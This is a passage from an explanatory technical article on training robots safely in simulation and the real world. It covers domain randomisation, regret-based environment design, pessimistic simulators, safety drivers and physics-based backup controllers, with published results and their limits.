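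Cutler and colleagues tested the method on a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car that had to lap an indoor track as fast as possible. One simulator assumed that the car followed every command perfectly, and a better one included wheel slip. In the first test, the agent chose from 125 combinations of one turning radius and two speeds for three laps. It needed fewer than half as many real trials as a one-way method, which could only move up, and both methods reached lap times of about 3.7 seconds. Without simulators, the agent would have needed at least 250 trials, because it had to try each combination twice. In the second test, the agent chose a radius and speed for every segment of the track and needed 35% fewer real samples than the one-way method.

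Each figure is an average of only three runs, and Cutler and colleagues counted samples instead of crashes. Fewer samples may not mean fewer crashes, because the simulators rule out only the failures they can predict, and unexpected failures can still happen on the real car.

### Correcting the simulator after something goes wrong

A simulator that was accurate at the start of a job can become inaccurate when a part breaks or snow falls. In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, Yu and Liu (2026) update the simulator while the robot is working. They first train the policy in simulation with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random. In the field, the system compares the robot's last two seconds of movement with a normal sample. If they differ enough, a neural network estimates which settings, such as friction or the resistance of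 each wheel, would explain the recent movement.

No settings may fit exactly, so the network also estimates what the simulator still gets wrong:

$$\text{next state} = \text{simulator's prediction} + \text{learned correction} + \text{noise}$$

The correction covers errors in the robot's predicted motion and in its map of the ground. The system then creates many simulators that fit the evidence, trains the policy in them for a fifth of a second, and returns it to the robot. A second policy keeps these simulators from becoming too extreme to learn in, because a robot on almost frictionless ground slides and earns little reward.

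Yu and Liu tested the system on a four-wheeled robot with a broken front axle. The robot had to complete a figure-of-eight course without rolling over or needing help. On laboratory floors, every method succeeded every time. On rough ground with snow, mud and wet grass, the full system succeeded in 19 of 27 runs (70%), compared with 14 of 27 (52%) without the learned correction and 7 of 27 (26%) for a policy trained directly on the robot's own recent experience. With so few runs, the evidence for updating the simulator is much stronger than the evidence for the correction. The network also estimated almost no resistance in the broken wheel, consistent with the fault.

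The trigger flagged all 2,160 abnormal stretches of movement in the field, but missed one in five in simulated tests on rough ground. It is also poor at detecting gradual changes, such as tyre wear. The policy doesn't automatically return to its old behaviour when the old conditions return, so a robot that has adapted to snow may handle dry ground differently from how it did in earlier tests.

### Hand-made and automatic schedules

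To write a schedule by hand, a designer has to know which tasks are easy for the agent and which prepare it for others. This can work well. In Shukla and colleagues' experiments, an expert's curriculum did about as well as the one found by automatic search. But the designer may guess wrong, and the schedule doesn't adjust. GRADIENT computes its path, but it failed in the same way when the path led to unreachable goals. A rule for when to move on, such as Shukla and colleagues' 85% success rate, keeps the agent from advancing too early but can't repair a badly chosen stage.

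Automatic schedules replace the work of ordering tasks with the work of defining how similar they are. CURROT needs a good measure of the distance between contexts, along with adjustable settings, a target distribution, some contexts the agent can already handle, a return threshold and a maximum step. For the locked-door task, Klink and colleagues had to design a distance measure that accounted for the door and the key. The maze result shows that a poor measure can ruin training completely.

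Klink and colleagues note that earlier research showed that automatically finding the best curriculum can take more computation than learning the target task from scratch. CURROT avoids a full search by planning only one step ahead, and ACuTE searches where episodes take little computation.

With a fixed schedule, engineers can inspect every stage before training starts, which is an advantage for dangerous tasks. CURROT chooses its contexts during training, based only on reward. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) shows that CURROT can therefore place practice goals in the middle of hazards.

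## What if the real conditions are not known in advance?

A company that sends its delivery robot to a new city may not know how slippery the pavements get or how people there behave around robots. CURROT and similar methods need a target distribution to move towards, so they are of little use here. Designers can instead train the robot in many different simulated worlds, so that it is more likely to be prepared for the real one.

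### Domain randomisation

In *domain randomisation*, the designer gives each uncertain setting a range, and the simulator draws new values for every episode. The robot might carry 2 kilograms over dry ground in one episode and 15 kilograms over wet ground in the next. Training maximises the average reward across these episodes, so a policy that works only at one level of friction scores badly.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, call domain randomization the standard tool for moving policies from simulation to reality, citing Josh Tobin and colleagues (2017) and Xue Bin Peng and colleagues (2018). Nick Jakobi had already described a similar idea for evolved robots in 1997.

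Randomising a simulation can make a network trained in it much more accurate on real images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on simulated images to estimate which way a cube was facing. Without randomisation, its error was about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. When they varied the lighting, materials and camera positions, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

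The designer still has to choose the ranges. Narrow ranges may leave out the real conditions, while wide ones can make the task too hard for an untrained agent.

### Widening the ranges during training

Akkaya and colleagues, who worked at the AI company OpenAI, turned domain randomisation into a curriculum. Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, starts in a single simulated environment and widens each range when the agent copes at its edge:

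1. Set every setting to its value on the real robot, as far as it is known.
2. In some episodes, hold one setting at the edge of its range, draw the others at random, and record how well the agent does.
3. After enough episodes at that edge, average the results. Move the edge outwards by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and inwards if it is below a lower one.
4. In all other episodes, draw every setting from its current range and train the agent.

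If the delivery robot has trained with friction between 0.5 and 0.7 and does well at 0.5, the range might widen to 0.45–0.7. In OpenAI's project, the simulated gravity eventually varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on a robot hand that had to turn a block to a series of requested positions. In simulation, training with growing ranges reached good results much sooner than training with any of four fixed ranges, and training took longer with wider fixed ranges. This is evidence that the curriculum speeds up learning.

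After about 14 days of training each, a policy trained with automatic ranges and one trained with manually set ranges did about equally well in simulation, averaging 40.5 and 42.5 successes in a row out of a possible 50. On the real hand, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 and the other 2.7. But the manually set ranges came from an earlier project, and nobody had retuned them after changes to the hardware. The earlier project's policy had averaged 18.8 on the old hardware.

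The hand then had to solve a Rubik's cube without dropping it, using moves worked out by ordinary software. A full solution took 43 steps, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Each policy had only ten trials. The best one completed at least half the steps in 60% of its trials and all of them in 20%, while the policy with hand-set ranges never got halfway. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, the best policy got halfway in 20% of trials and never finished.

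The best policy had also trained for months, while the one with hand-set ranges had trained for two weeks. After two weeks, a policy with automatic ranges did not get halfway either, but it completed an average of 3.8 steps, compared with 1.8 for the policy with hand-set ranges. Over the whole project, the hand practised for about 13,000 simulated years.

The policy had a memory, and it seemed to use the first few moves to work out how the cube behaved. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. Failures were most common early on, and became more common again when Akkaya and colleagues suddenly changed the physics. Dropping a cube does no harm, but a delivery robot that learned a pavement's grip this way could be most dangerous just after arriving on a new street.

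### When the simulators are too optimistic

Domain randomisation can include a limit on unsafe behaviour, usually averaged across the simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can meet this limit in training and break it in reality, even if every simulator is almost right.

Their proof uses an example like this one. A robot chooses between two routes, either of which may bring it into a busy square, where it earns more reward but also incurs a cost. In every simulator, the first route leads to the square 55% of the time and the second 50%. In reality, the figures are 60% and 55%. If the cost limit allows the robot to enter the square 55% of the time, training selects the first route, which exceeds the limit in reality. This can happen however small the gap between the simulators and reality is, because a policy that maximises reward tends to use up the whole limit.

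As and colleagues also show how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,G(\pi)$$

*C*<sub>sim</sub> is the average cost across the simulators, and *G* is the average gap between the simulated and the real next state in the situations the policy reaches. *L* is how sharply future cost can change when the state changes slightly, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the fraction equals 99 times *L*, so small errors at each step can add up to a large extra cost.

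Nobody can measure the gap without real data. As and colleagues' method, SPiDR (short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization"), therefore uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At each step, several simulators with different settings predict the next state from the same state and action. The method adds the variance of their predictions, *v*, to the cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

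Suppose two simulators predict that the delivery robot will be moving at 0.5 and 0.7 metres per second after it brakes on dry ground, a variance of 0.01. On wet leaves they predict 0.2 and 1.0, a variance of 0.16. If the weight λ is 2, braking adds 0.02 to the cost on dry ground and 0.32 on leaves. The robot learns to avoid leaves, or to cross them slowly, even if it never hits anyone on them in simulation.

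As and colleagues prove that the policy's expected cost in the real environment is within the limit as long as the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. Disagreement among the simulators is a good enough substitute for that effect only if the real environment behaves much like the average of the simulators and λ is large enough. If all the simulators make the same mistake, their predictions may agree and the penalty will be too small. The guarantee covers only average cost, and there may be no policy that satisfies the stricter limit. Tangri and Calliess add that the guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify a particular policy in a particular real environment.

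In experiments with a radio-controlled car and a four-legged robot, SPiDR kept the cost within the limit on both. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but went far over it in reality. For the four-legged robot, the cost counted how often a joint came near the end of its range, where the legs can hit each other. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the four-legged robot.

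To choose λ, As and colleagues started with a large value on the real machine and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the limit. The robots therefore needed some real trials to perform their best, and the first trial was safe only if the starting λ was large enough.

### Level regret

Choosing settings at random seldom produces a coherent challenge, such as a maze or a pavement that roadworks have narrowed to a winding path. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that the designer list only what can vary, such as the positions of obstacles, and let an algorithm choose useful combinations. They called this *unsupervised environment design*. Researchers call each fully specified version of the environment a *level*.

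An algorithm that looks for the levels with the lowest scores will soon find impossible ones, such as a maze with a walled-in goal. Dennis and colleagues instead look for high *level regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible score} - \text{agent's score}$$

| Level | Best possible score | Agent's score | Level regret |
|---|---|---|---|
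| Wide, empty pavement | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Address behind a locked gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavement with roadworks | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The algorithm picks the roadworks, where the agent can improve the most. It does not pick the locked gate, although the agent scores lowest there.

A *minimax regret* policy makes an agent's largest regret on any level as small as possible. Suppose successful deliveries score between 8 and 10, failures score between 0 and 1, and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. That policy's regret is never more than 2. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 7 there, so a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level. Dennis and colleagues prove this for any task in which the gap between success and failure scores is larger than the range of scores within either outcome.

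### PAIRED, level replay and ACCEL

The best possible score on a level is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent on the same levels. A third network generates the levels, and its reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. If a level is impossible, both agents fail and this reward is zero.

The levels then become harder as the first agent improves. Suppose the first agent scores 0 on both a short maze and a long one, while the second scores 9 on the short maze and 6 on the long one because the long maze takes more time. The builder gets a higher reward for the short maze until the first agent learns to solve it.

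Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed and that were not used in training. The agent trained with PAIRED solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. An agent trained on the lowest-scoring levels solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and one trained with domain randomisation never solved either. Dennis and colleagues also proved that the first agent has a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which none of the networks can do better by changing, but training may never reach one. The regret estimate can also miss a weakness that both agents share, because a solvable level on which both fail looks the same as an impossible one.

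*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) doesn't require training a builder. It stores levels the agent has already visited and replays those from which the agent seems likely to learn most. It also favours levels it hasn't used for a while. The original version had no guarantee of robustness. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) showed how to provide one, again only at equilibrium. In the revised version, the agent trains only on levels selected for replay, while the algorithm scores new random levels without training the agent on them.

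In a large space of possible levels, random search may rarely find a good one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL, a method that makes small changes to levels with high estimated regret. ACCEL starts with empty rooms, adds or removes blocks, moves the goal, and keeps a new level only if its estimated regret is also high. It relies on similar levels having similar regret. On unfamiliar mazes, agents trained with ACCEL had a typical success rate close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for level replay, the next-best method. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found that PAIRED's results came close to those of replay methods after changes that included rewarding the builder and both agents for more varied behaviour.

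### Do these methods really find high-regret levels?

Level replay and ACCEL have no second agent, so they usually estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. One estimate measures how far the agent's results exceed its predictions. The other compares its predictions with its highest score so far on the level.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates on 2,500 levels in which a simulated robot navigated using distance sensors. Neither estimate reliably picked out the levels the robot could solve only some of the time. Both often gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered, so much of its training was wasted. When four robots shared the space, the established methods did no better than domain randomisation.

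Regret itself was not the problem. When Rutherford and colleagues used a score close to true regret, and left out impossible levels, training worked well. But designers usually can't calculate true regret, so they proposed a simpler score, which they call *learnability*:

$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1-p)$$

Learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. It is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Florensa and colleagues chose the starting points for their reverse curriculum in a similar way.

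The new method typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. After 50 rounds of training, it selects again. To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each finished agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, picked out the ones where it did worst, and tested it on them again. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates, but the agent trained with the new method did better on its worst levels. This matters for safety because an agent can have a good average success rate and still fail nearly always in a few conditions.

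The method needs many extra simulated episodes. Rutherford and colleagues tested it only on tasks with a clear pass or fail and no randomness in the outcome. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still describes the two older estimates as typical for level replay.

Learnability can also neglect levels where failures are rare but dangerous. If the delivery robot injures somebody on one trip in a thousand and otherwise succeeds, the level's learnability is only about 0.001, so the robot will hardly ever practise that level. Level regret is also low unless the reward includes a large penalty for injuries. Training based on either score favours levels where the agent can earn more reward, which may not be where it does most harm.

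### Looking for states that may be unsafe

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, from June 2026, chooses training situations by safety instead. After some ordinary training, the method collects 1,000 of the agent's runs and marks which ones broke a safety rule. It then draws two boundaries around the states that seem safe, one strict and one lenient. States between the boundaries are "tentatively unsafe" because the runs do not show whether the agent can handle them.

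The method uses a neural network trained to generate similar states to find more of these uncertain ones. The agent then continues training from starting points that tend to lead to them, and the method recalculates the lower and upper bounds on the probability that the agent breaks the rule. The bounds are meant to hold with 99.9% confidence.

| Task | After initial training | After targeted training | After more ordinary training |
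|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| Balancing a pole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The best of the other curricula reached 9% to 24% for the walker and 10% to 19% for the pole. Targeted training gave the lowest upper bounds, but a policy that may break a safety rule in as many as 15% or 18% of runs is far from ready for a busy street. The calculation also assumes that the agent's runs in training are representative of its runs in use, which is uncertain when the real conditions are unknown.

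### Conditions that the simulator cannot express

All these methods are limited to what the simulator can represent. If it has no ice, automatic domain randomisation has no ice setting to vary, and methods that select levels by regret have no icy levels to select. SPiDR's simulators can differ in how far the robot slides on wet ground, but this difference is a poor guide to how it would behave on ice if none of them includes ice.

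An agent may still cope with conditions that were not in its training. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, could turn faces of the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together. But Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeded, and none of the guarantees above covers such cases.

Wider ranges do not necessarily help. As and colleagues trained a simulated racing car with a simplified model and tested it with a more realistic one that included tyre forces. Even when they widened the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the car trained with domain randomisation still exceeded its cost limit. SPiDR kept the car within the limit in this test, although none of its training simulators included tyre forces. The simulators' predictions presumably differed most in the kinds of driving where those forces matter, but a designer can't count on that being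 true for other missing effects.

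## How much realism is worth its risk early in training?

No simulator includes everything, so a delivery robot eventually has to act on a real street. What it learns there is reliable, but its mistakes can injure people, and it makes most of them early in training. Those early mistakes would be harmless in a simulator, but the simulator might teach the robot to brake in a way suited to a road surface that doesn't exist. Developers therefore have to decide how much early training to do in realistic conditions.

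### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose a robot that trains only on real streets fails 20 times in its first 100 trials, 10 times in the next 100, 5 times in the next 100, and so on. It fails about 40 times in total, half of them in the first 100 trials.

If the robot first practises for 300 trials in a perfect simulator, the first 35 failures happen there and about 5 remain for the street. If the simulator is poor, the robot might still fail in 10% of trials when it reaches the street, as if it had practised only 100 times, and then fail about 20 times there. A misleading simulator could teach habits that raise the initial failure rate above 20%.

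| Training before the street | Failure rate on arrival | Failures on the street |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40 |
| 300 trials, perfect simulator | 2.5% | 5 |
| 300 trials, poor simulator | 10% | 20 |
| 300 trials, misleading simulator | 30% | 60 |

Another 100 trials in the perfect simulator would halve the remaining failures again. In the poor simulator they might change nothing, because the robot's failures now come from the simulator's errors rather than a lack of practice.

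Safeguards can matter as much as simulation. If a person walks behind the robot and stops it in time in nine out of ten failures, training entirely on the street causes about 4 accidents, slightly fewer than the 5 that occur without a supervisor after training in a perfect simulator. Using both the supervisor and the poor simulator reduces the total to about 2.

The model treats all failures as equally bad, but practice may not remove the ones that injure people, as in the lock example.

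### How small errors add up

Tangri and Calliess give a limit on how much a policy's expected cost can rise when it moves from a simulator to reality:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) - C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \le \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here *c*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount factor. The errors ε₀ and ε<sub>T</sub> lie between 0 and 1. ε₀ measures how much the starting conditions differ between simulation and reality. ε<sub>T</sub> measures how much the effects of the agent's actions differ, averaged over the situations that the policy reaches in simulation. An ε<sub>T</sub> of 0.001 means roughly that reality departs from the simulation once in 1,000 steps.

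Suppose that *c*<sub>max</sub> is 1, γ is 0.99, ε<sub>T</sub> is 0.001 and the starting conditions are identical. The highest possible total cost is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and the bound allows the real cost to exceed the simulated cost by up to 9.9. The 9.9 comes from multiplying the combined weight of an episode's steps (100) by ε<sub>T</sub> (0.001) and by the most that a departure at any step can add to the cost that follows (99).

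An error of one in a thousand can therefore add almost a tenth of the maximum cost, because a single departure can put the robot in a situation that affects every later step. The bound grows quickly with the length of the task. If γ is 0.9, so that only about ten steps matter, the bound is 0.09 out of a possible 10. If γ is 0.999, it is 999 out of a possible 1,000, so it rules out almost nothing.

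The actual increase is usually much smaller. The bound assumes that after each departure the robot incurs the maximum cost at every remaining step, but a real robot whose wheel slips can often correct itself a moment later. The bound also doesn't depend on the size of a departure. If the simulated robot always stops after exactly 50 centimetres and the real one after exactly 51, the error for that action is 1, the same as if the real robot never stopped. The bound from As and colleagues does account for size.

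A designer who knew the errors could leave a margin for them. If the real cost limit is 25 and the cost could be as much as 9.9 higher in reality than in simulation, a policy that keeps its simulated cost below 15.1 is safe. But nobody can know ε<sub>T</sub> without real data, so Tangri and Calliess use a test on real data from an older, safe policy to decide whether to deploy a new one.

### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

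Developers can estimate the gap between a simulator and a real machine by running the same commands on both. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes this test on a four-legged robot. With 95% confidence, the largest difference in 100 random comparisons was greater than at least 97% of all the differences that such sampling could produce. If more than 3% of differences were larger, 100 random samples would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. The remaining differences, up to 3% of the total, could still include the dangerous cases.

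A policy's success rate and safety rate can also change by different amounts when it moves from simulation to reality. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot trained with a constraint on its worst outcomes succeeded 98.3% of the time in simulation and in 90.0% of 500 real trials. Its safety rate was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% in reality. Sensor noise and slow motors stopped the robot from finishing some tasks, but its cautious driving left room for such errors. The real laboratory had the same layout as the simulated one, so a street would be a harder test.

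### A training stage between simulation and reality

Engineers often test autonomous cars on tracks before public roads. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, made this step part of training. Their robot had to cross furnished rooms using a camera. In the first stage, called Sim, it trained in 500 rooms with randomly arranged furniture, where collisions didn't matter. In the second, called Lab, it continued training in more realistic rooms, where the aim was to avoid collisions during training too. In the last stage, called Real, the robot operated in new rooms.

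In Sim, the robot learns one policy for reaching the goal and a backup policy that only avoids obstacles. It also learns to estimate how dangerous each action is:

$$Q(s,a) = \max\left\{\, g(s),\; \min_{a'} Q(s',a') \right\}$$

Here *s*′ is the state after the action, and *g* is minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, so *g* is zero at a collision. *Q* shows how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes action *a* and then does its best to stay safe. Suppose the required margin is 10 centimetres. If an action would bring the robot within 8 centimetres of a table even with the best possible swerve afterwards, the backup policy takes over. Because this method uses distances, the robot can also learn from near misses, whereas earlier methods learned only from whether a collision happened.

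Hsu and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones in five kinds of Lab. It reduced safety violations by 4% to 77% during Lab training and by 26% to 54% afterwards. In the most realistic rooms, the reductions were 23% and 28%. In those rooms, the robot succeeded in 68% of tests with a small margin, 79% with a medium one and 76% with a large one. With the large margin, the backup policy sometimes steered the robot away from its goal and into a tight space it couldn't escape.

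The Lab stage also provides a guarantee for new rooms, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$\text{success in new rooms} \ge \text{success in Lab rooms} - \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

*N* is the number of Lab rooms. For each run, the robot picks a policy at random from a family of similar ones, and *D* measures how far Lab training shifted that family. Hsu and colleagues set δ to 1%. Even if *D* is zero, the guaranteed success rate is 57 percentage points below the measured rate when *N* is 10, 19 points below when *N* is 100, and 7 points below when *N* is 1,000. In the realistic rooms, the backup policy helped raise the guaranteed success rate from 37% to 79%.

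Few developers have hundreds of real rooms to train in, and Hsu and colleagues simulated their Lab too. Their experiments show that a robot can have fewer accidents in a second, more realistic simulator, but the robot didn't learn in a physical laboratory. The guarantee also depends on the new rooms resembling the Lab rooms, which is less certain when the Lab is simulated and the new rooms are real. Hsu and colleagues tested the finished policies on a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces, with three runs in each, and the robot did better than with the other methods.

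### Caution in an unfamiliar environment

A person driving a hire car for the first time goes slowly until they know how it brakes and how wide it is. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, gave agents a similar strategy, called CARL. The agent first trains with domain randomisation, while several neural networks learn to predict what each action will do and whether it will end in a catastrophe. In the new environment, the agent plans a few steps ahead and chooses the actions with the highest score:

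$$\text{score} = \text{predicted reward} - \lambda \times \text{predicted risk}$$

The risk at each step is the share of networks that put the probability of a catastrophe above 50%. If two of five networks predict that a robot will clip the kerb, the risk is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues made λ, the weight on risk, very large, so the agent avoids risky actions if it can. As it gathers data in the new environment, its predictions improve and it can become less cautious.

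In one test, the CARL agent trained with simulated cars between 0.05 and 0.10 units wide and then had to take a right turn with a car 0.20 units wide. Agents using the other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every attempt. The CARL agent hit it much less often, and its collision rate fell over ten rounds of practice. It was the only agent that made the turn. It drove more slowly than the others, took wider turns and sometimes reversed to correct its course.

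CARL worked less well when an agent trained on poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long had to balance one at least 1.5 units long. Nearly every attempt failed, although the CARL agent kept the pole up longer. On familiar cars and poles, caution slightly reduced the reward.

More caution did not always make the agent safer. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold for predicting a catastrophe from 50% to 25%, the car often failed to turn, and sometimes hit a different edge of the road that it hadn't encountered in training. An agent that maximised its reward in the worse half of predicted outcomes, with no separate measure of danger, also did worse on most tasks. All the target environments were simulated, so these results are evidence about adapting to new dynamics but not about simulator errors.

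### Learning on a real car with a safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a policy from scratch on a real two-seat electric car weighing 500 kilograms. The car had to follow its lane on 250 metres of private road using one camera. A safety driver sat inside and took over when the car left the lane and couldn't recover. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the policy learned to drive as far as possible without an intervention.

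Kendall and colleagues did not train the policy in simulation, but they used a simulator to choose training settings, such as the learning rate. In the simulator, they also found that ending episodes more readily after a mistake produced a better policy. If the same is true on the road, a driver who takes over early doesn't slow learning.

| Policy | Training on the road | Interventions in the test |
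|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | 34 |
| Driving straight ahead | none | 11 |
| Learning from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learning from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 |

The most successful policy drove the whole road after practising over a total of 195.5 metres, less than the road's length. These are the best results for each method, on one simple task.

The safety driver's interventions let the car learn from mistakes that could otherwise have caused crashes. But the driver also limited what the car could try. Larger random variations in steering would have taught the policy more, but Kendall and colleagues had to keep them small enough for the driver to anticipate. They also point out that interventions become rarer as the policy improves, so the car gets less information about its remaining mistakes. Drivers also find it hardest to stay alert for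 these rare mistakes.

In the more recent *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle behaved almost randomly for its first 10,000 steps, and people often had to take over. Takeovers became less frequent over the next 30,000 steps, but the vehicle's speed still fluctuated. The same paper gives an idea of how dangerous learning without human help would be. In a driving simulator, a standard algorithm caused about 7,900 units of safety cost in a million training steps, or about 8 per 1,000 steps, compared with about 0.5 for human drivers.

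### A backup based on physics

A person may react too slowly to stop a walking robot from falling. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) used an automatic backup while a four-legged robot learned on real ground. A learning agent, the "student", tries to do the task well. A trigger switches between the student and a "teacher", a controller calculated from the robot's physics whose only job is to keep the robot safe.

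Mao and colleagues define a safe range for measurements such as the robot's height and speed, and a narrower range inside it. The student controls the robot within the narrower range, and the teacher takes over at its edge to bring the robot back. The space between the two ranges gives the teacher time to react. The student also learns from recordings of the teacher's actions. The closer the robot is to danger, the more of these recordings the student trains on, because the student would otherwise see few examples of the situations that matter most for safety.

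Mao and colleagues trained the student in simulation at 0.6 metres per second, then let it learn on a real robot at 0.35. Within 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the student could walk safely with the teacher switched off. A competing policy, trained in simulation with random delays and friction, could not keep the real robot within the safe range. It had no backup to prevent falls, even when it continued to learn on the robot.

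In another experiment, the student learned from scratch in a simulated landscape with uneven ground and ice. Robots using four other safe-learning methods fell or hit something. The physics-based teacher alone completed the course in 55.5 seconds, and the full system took 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy. Learning therefore made the robot faster and more efficient in this experiment, but the teacher was already safe without it.

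The teacher's guarantee holds only if the error in its physical model stays within a known limit. The system tries to estimate this error and compensate for it while the robot is moving. That approach suits problems such as falling over, which engineers can describe with equations. A delivery robot also has to avoid pedestrians, and no comparably simple equation predicts what a pedestrian will do next.

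In all these projects, people set the rules for taking over before training began. An automatic teacher can also learn which interventions to use, as it does in Turchetta and colleagues' method.

### When to start collecting real data

The main reason to collect real data early is that developers can't otherwise tell a good simulator from a poor one. Suppose that, in the simple model, they first run 20 trials on the street, causing about 4 failures. If the results let them correct the poor simulator, the robot later fails about 5 times instead of 20, for a total of about 9 failures. If the results don't help, the total is about 24.

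An engineer steering the robot by remote control, or an older and safer policy, can collect this data instead of the learning agent. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) recommends a similar order for two-legged robots: first match the simulator to measurements of the real machine, then train the policy with variations based on those measurements, and finally let it adapt in use. But careful driving produces little information about dangerous situations such as skidding, so some tests near the robot's limits are still necessary, preferably at low speed and away from people.

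The case for waiting is strongest for exploration, and it holds even when the method is designed to respect a cost limit. Tangri and Calliess tested one such method, which updated its policy directly in a simulated target environment. It earned the most reward of the four methods they compared, but often used policies that exceeded the limit.

Delaying real-world practice matters less when crashes do little damage. After pre-training, the small car in *FastRLAP* (2023) learned to drive fast in under 20 minutes of real practice and recovered from its collisions automatically. According to the paper, larger vehicles would probably need explicit safety measures, such as slowing down in unfamiliar situations.

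When a system can hurt people, letting it explore in the real world early in training depends on a safeguard that works in time, which is harder to provide as conditions become more realistic. In the one second a driver might take to react, Kendall and colleagues' car travelled less than 3 metres at 10 km/h, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres. An agent with live internet access may do irreversible damage before anyone notices.

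## Can a curriculum keep an agent safe while it learns?

The safety driver in Kendall and colleagues' car and the backup controller on Mao and colleagues' walking robot followed the same rules throughout training. A curriculum can instead relax the safeguards as the agent improves. It can also steer the agent towards safer tasks, change the cost limit, or have the agent learn the task before the safety rules.

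### Counting harm during training

Violation regret, the usual measure of harm during training, adds up the cost above the limit:

$$\text{violation regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\; C(\pi_k) - d\}$$

Here π<sub>*k*</sub> is the policy in episode *k*, *C* is its expected cost and *d* is the cost limit. If the limit is 1 and the costs in three successive episodes are 4, 2 and 0.5, the violation regret is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The last episode is below the limit, so it adds nothing, but it doesn't cancel any of the earlier violations. The total stops growing once the agent stays within the limit.

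Koprulu and colleagues calculate this total on the tasks the agent practises, which may be easier than the target tasks. A curriculum can therefore lower the total by keeping the agent away from danger until it is more skilled. But an agent that never moves also has no violation regret, so the total means little without a success rate.

### Changing the safeguards

Turchetta and colleagues call their method Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement learning (CISR). They compare it to an adult teaching a child to ride a bicycle with safeguards such as training wheels, each of which is enough to keep the child safe by itself. But a child who always uses training wheels never learns to balance, so the adult removes them once the child rides well. CISR's automatic teacher only chooses which safeguard to use and when to change it. It doesn't need to know how to do the task, just as the adult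 doesn't need to know how to ride.

Each safeguard consists of a set of *trigger states* and a rule for where to put the agent when it enters one. For the delivery robot, the trigger states might be the road and the half-metre of pavement next to it, and the rule might be to return the robot to the middle of the pavement. The robot earns no reward for a step in which the teacher intervenes. The teacher also sets a limit on the average number of interventions per episode, so that the robot doesn't learn to rely on them.

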